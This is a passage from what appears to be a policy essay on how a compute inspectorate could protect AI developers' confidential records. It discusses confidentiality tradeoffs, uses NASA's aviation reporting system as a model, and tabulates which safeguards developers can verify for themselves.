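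A compute law could use a similar system with shorter periods, since a FLOP total loses most of its value to rivals within a few years. The developer would mark individual lines rather than whole files and give a reason for each. An official outside the inspection team could check a random sample, and a developer that repeatedly made baseless claims could be required to get approval before marking anything else. These checks would give officials another power they could misuse, so the developer should be able to appeal before the agency releases anything.

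Even an honest system involves a tradeoff between what inspectors learn and what the public learns. Suppose a developer would tell inspectors ten facts in confidence but only four if the inspectors planned to publish them. With confidentiality, the inspectors would learn six more facts, but the public would learn nothing. Confidentiality is the better choice if the inspectors are competent and act on what they hear, but outsiders need some information to judge whether that is true.

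NASA reduces this conflict by publishing reports without names, which allowed journalists to read the warnings about LaGuardia. A compute inspectorate would have to be more careful because there are so few large developers. Even a published total can reveal secrets if it covers only two developers, since each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. The agency could instead publish how many facts it withheld, who decided to withhold them and for what kind of reason. OpenAI already allows a small part of this, since evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

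### What a developer can check for itself

Safeguards should affect candor more if developers can see them working. Developers can check some safeguards themselves, but many depend on what happens inside the agency after the inspectors leave.

| Safeguard | What the developer can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on its own premises | Which records inspectors open and what they carry out | What they remember and repeat |
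| Network tap with a fiber splitter | Everything the tap sends along the cable | That the tap has no hidden transmitter |
| Wiping the checking computers on site | That they return the random numbers that filled their storage | That they have no hidden storage |
| Limits on use | The wording, if the government publishes it | That officials obey it and later governments keep it |
| Access logs at the agency | The entries, if the agency shares them | That nobody opened the file without leaving an entry |
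| Deletion by the agency | A signed statement that it happened | That no backup or second office has a copy |
| Limits on later employment | Often, where a former inspector works | What he tells his new colleagues |

The developer can best check how its records are handled when they stay on its premises. Once a file reaches the agency, the developer has to rely mainly on other people's honesty and competence. Even NASA's identification strip requires some trust, because a pilot who gets it back can't prove that nobody photographed it first.

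An independent monitor can narrow this gap if the developer has some say in the choice and the monitor can inspect the agency without warning. The agency could also let the developer vary the layout or wording of a file slightly for each office without changing the facts. If a copy leaked, the developer could tell which office had held it. This would give each office a stronger reason to be careful, though it would not recover the secret or catch someone who repeated it from memory.

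Developers will judge the remaining safeguards mostly by the agency's record. According to AOPA, people were skeptical of NASA's aviation reporting system in its early years, and it earned their confidence by keeping secret the identities of people who filed reports. A new compute inspectorate would have no such record, so it should begin with checks that developers can watch, and should ask for copies only when those checks fail.
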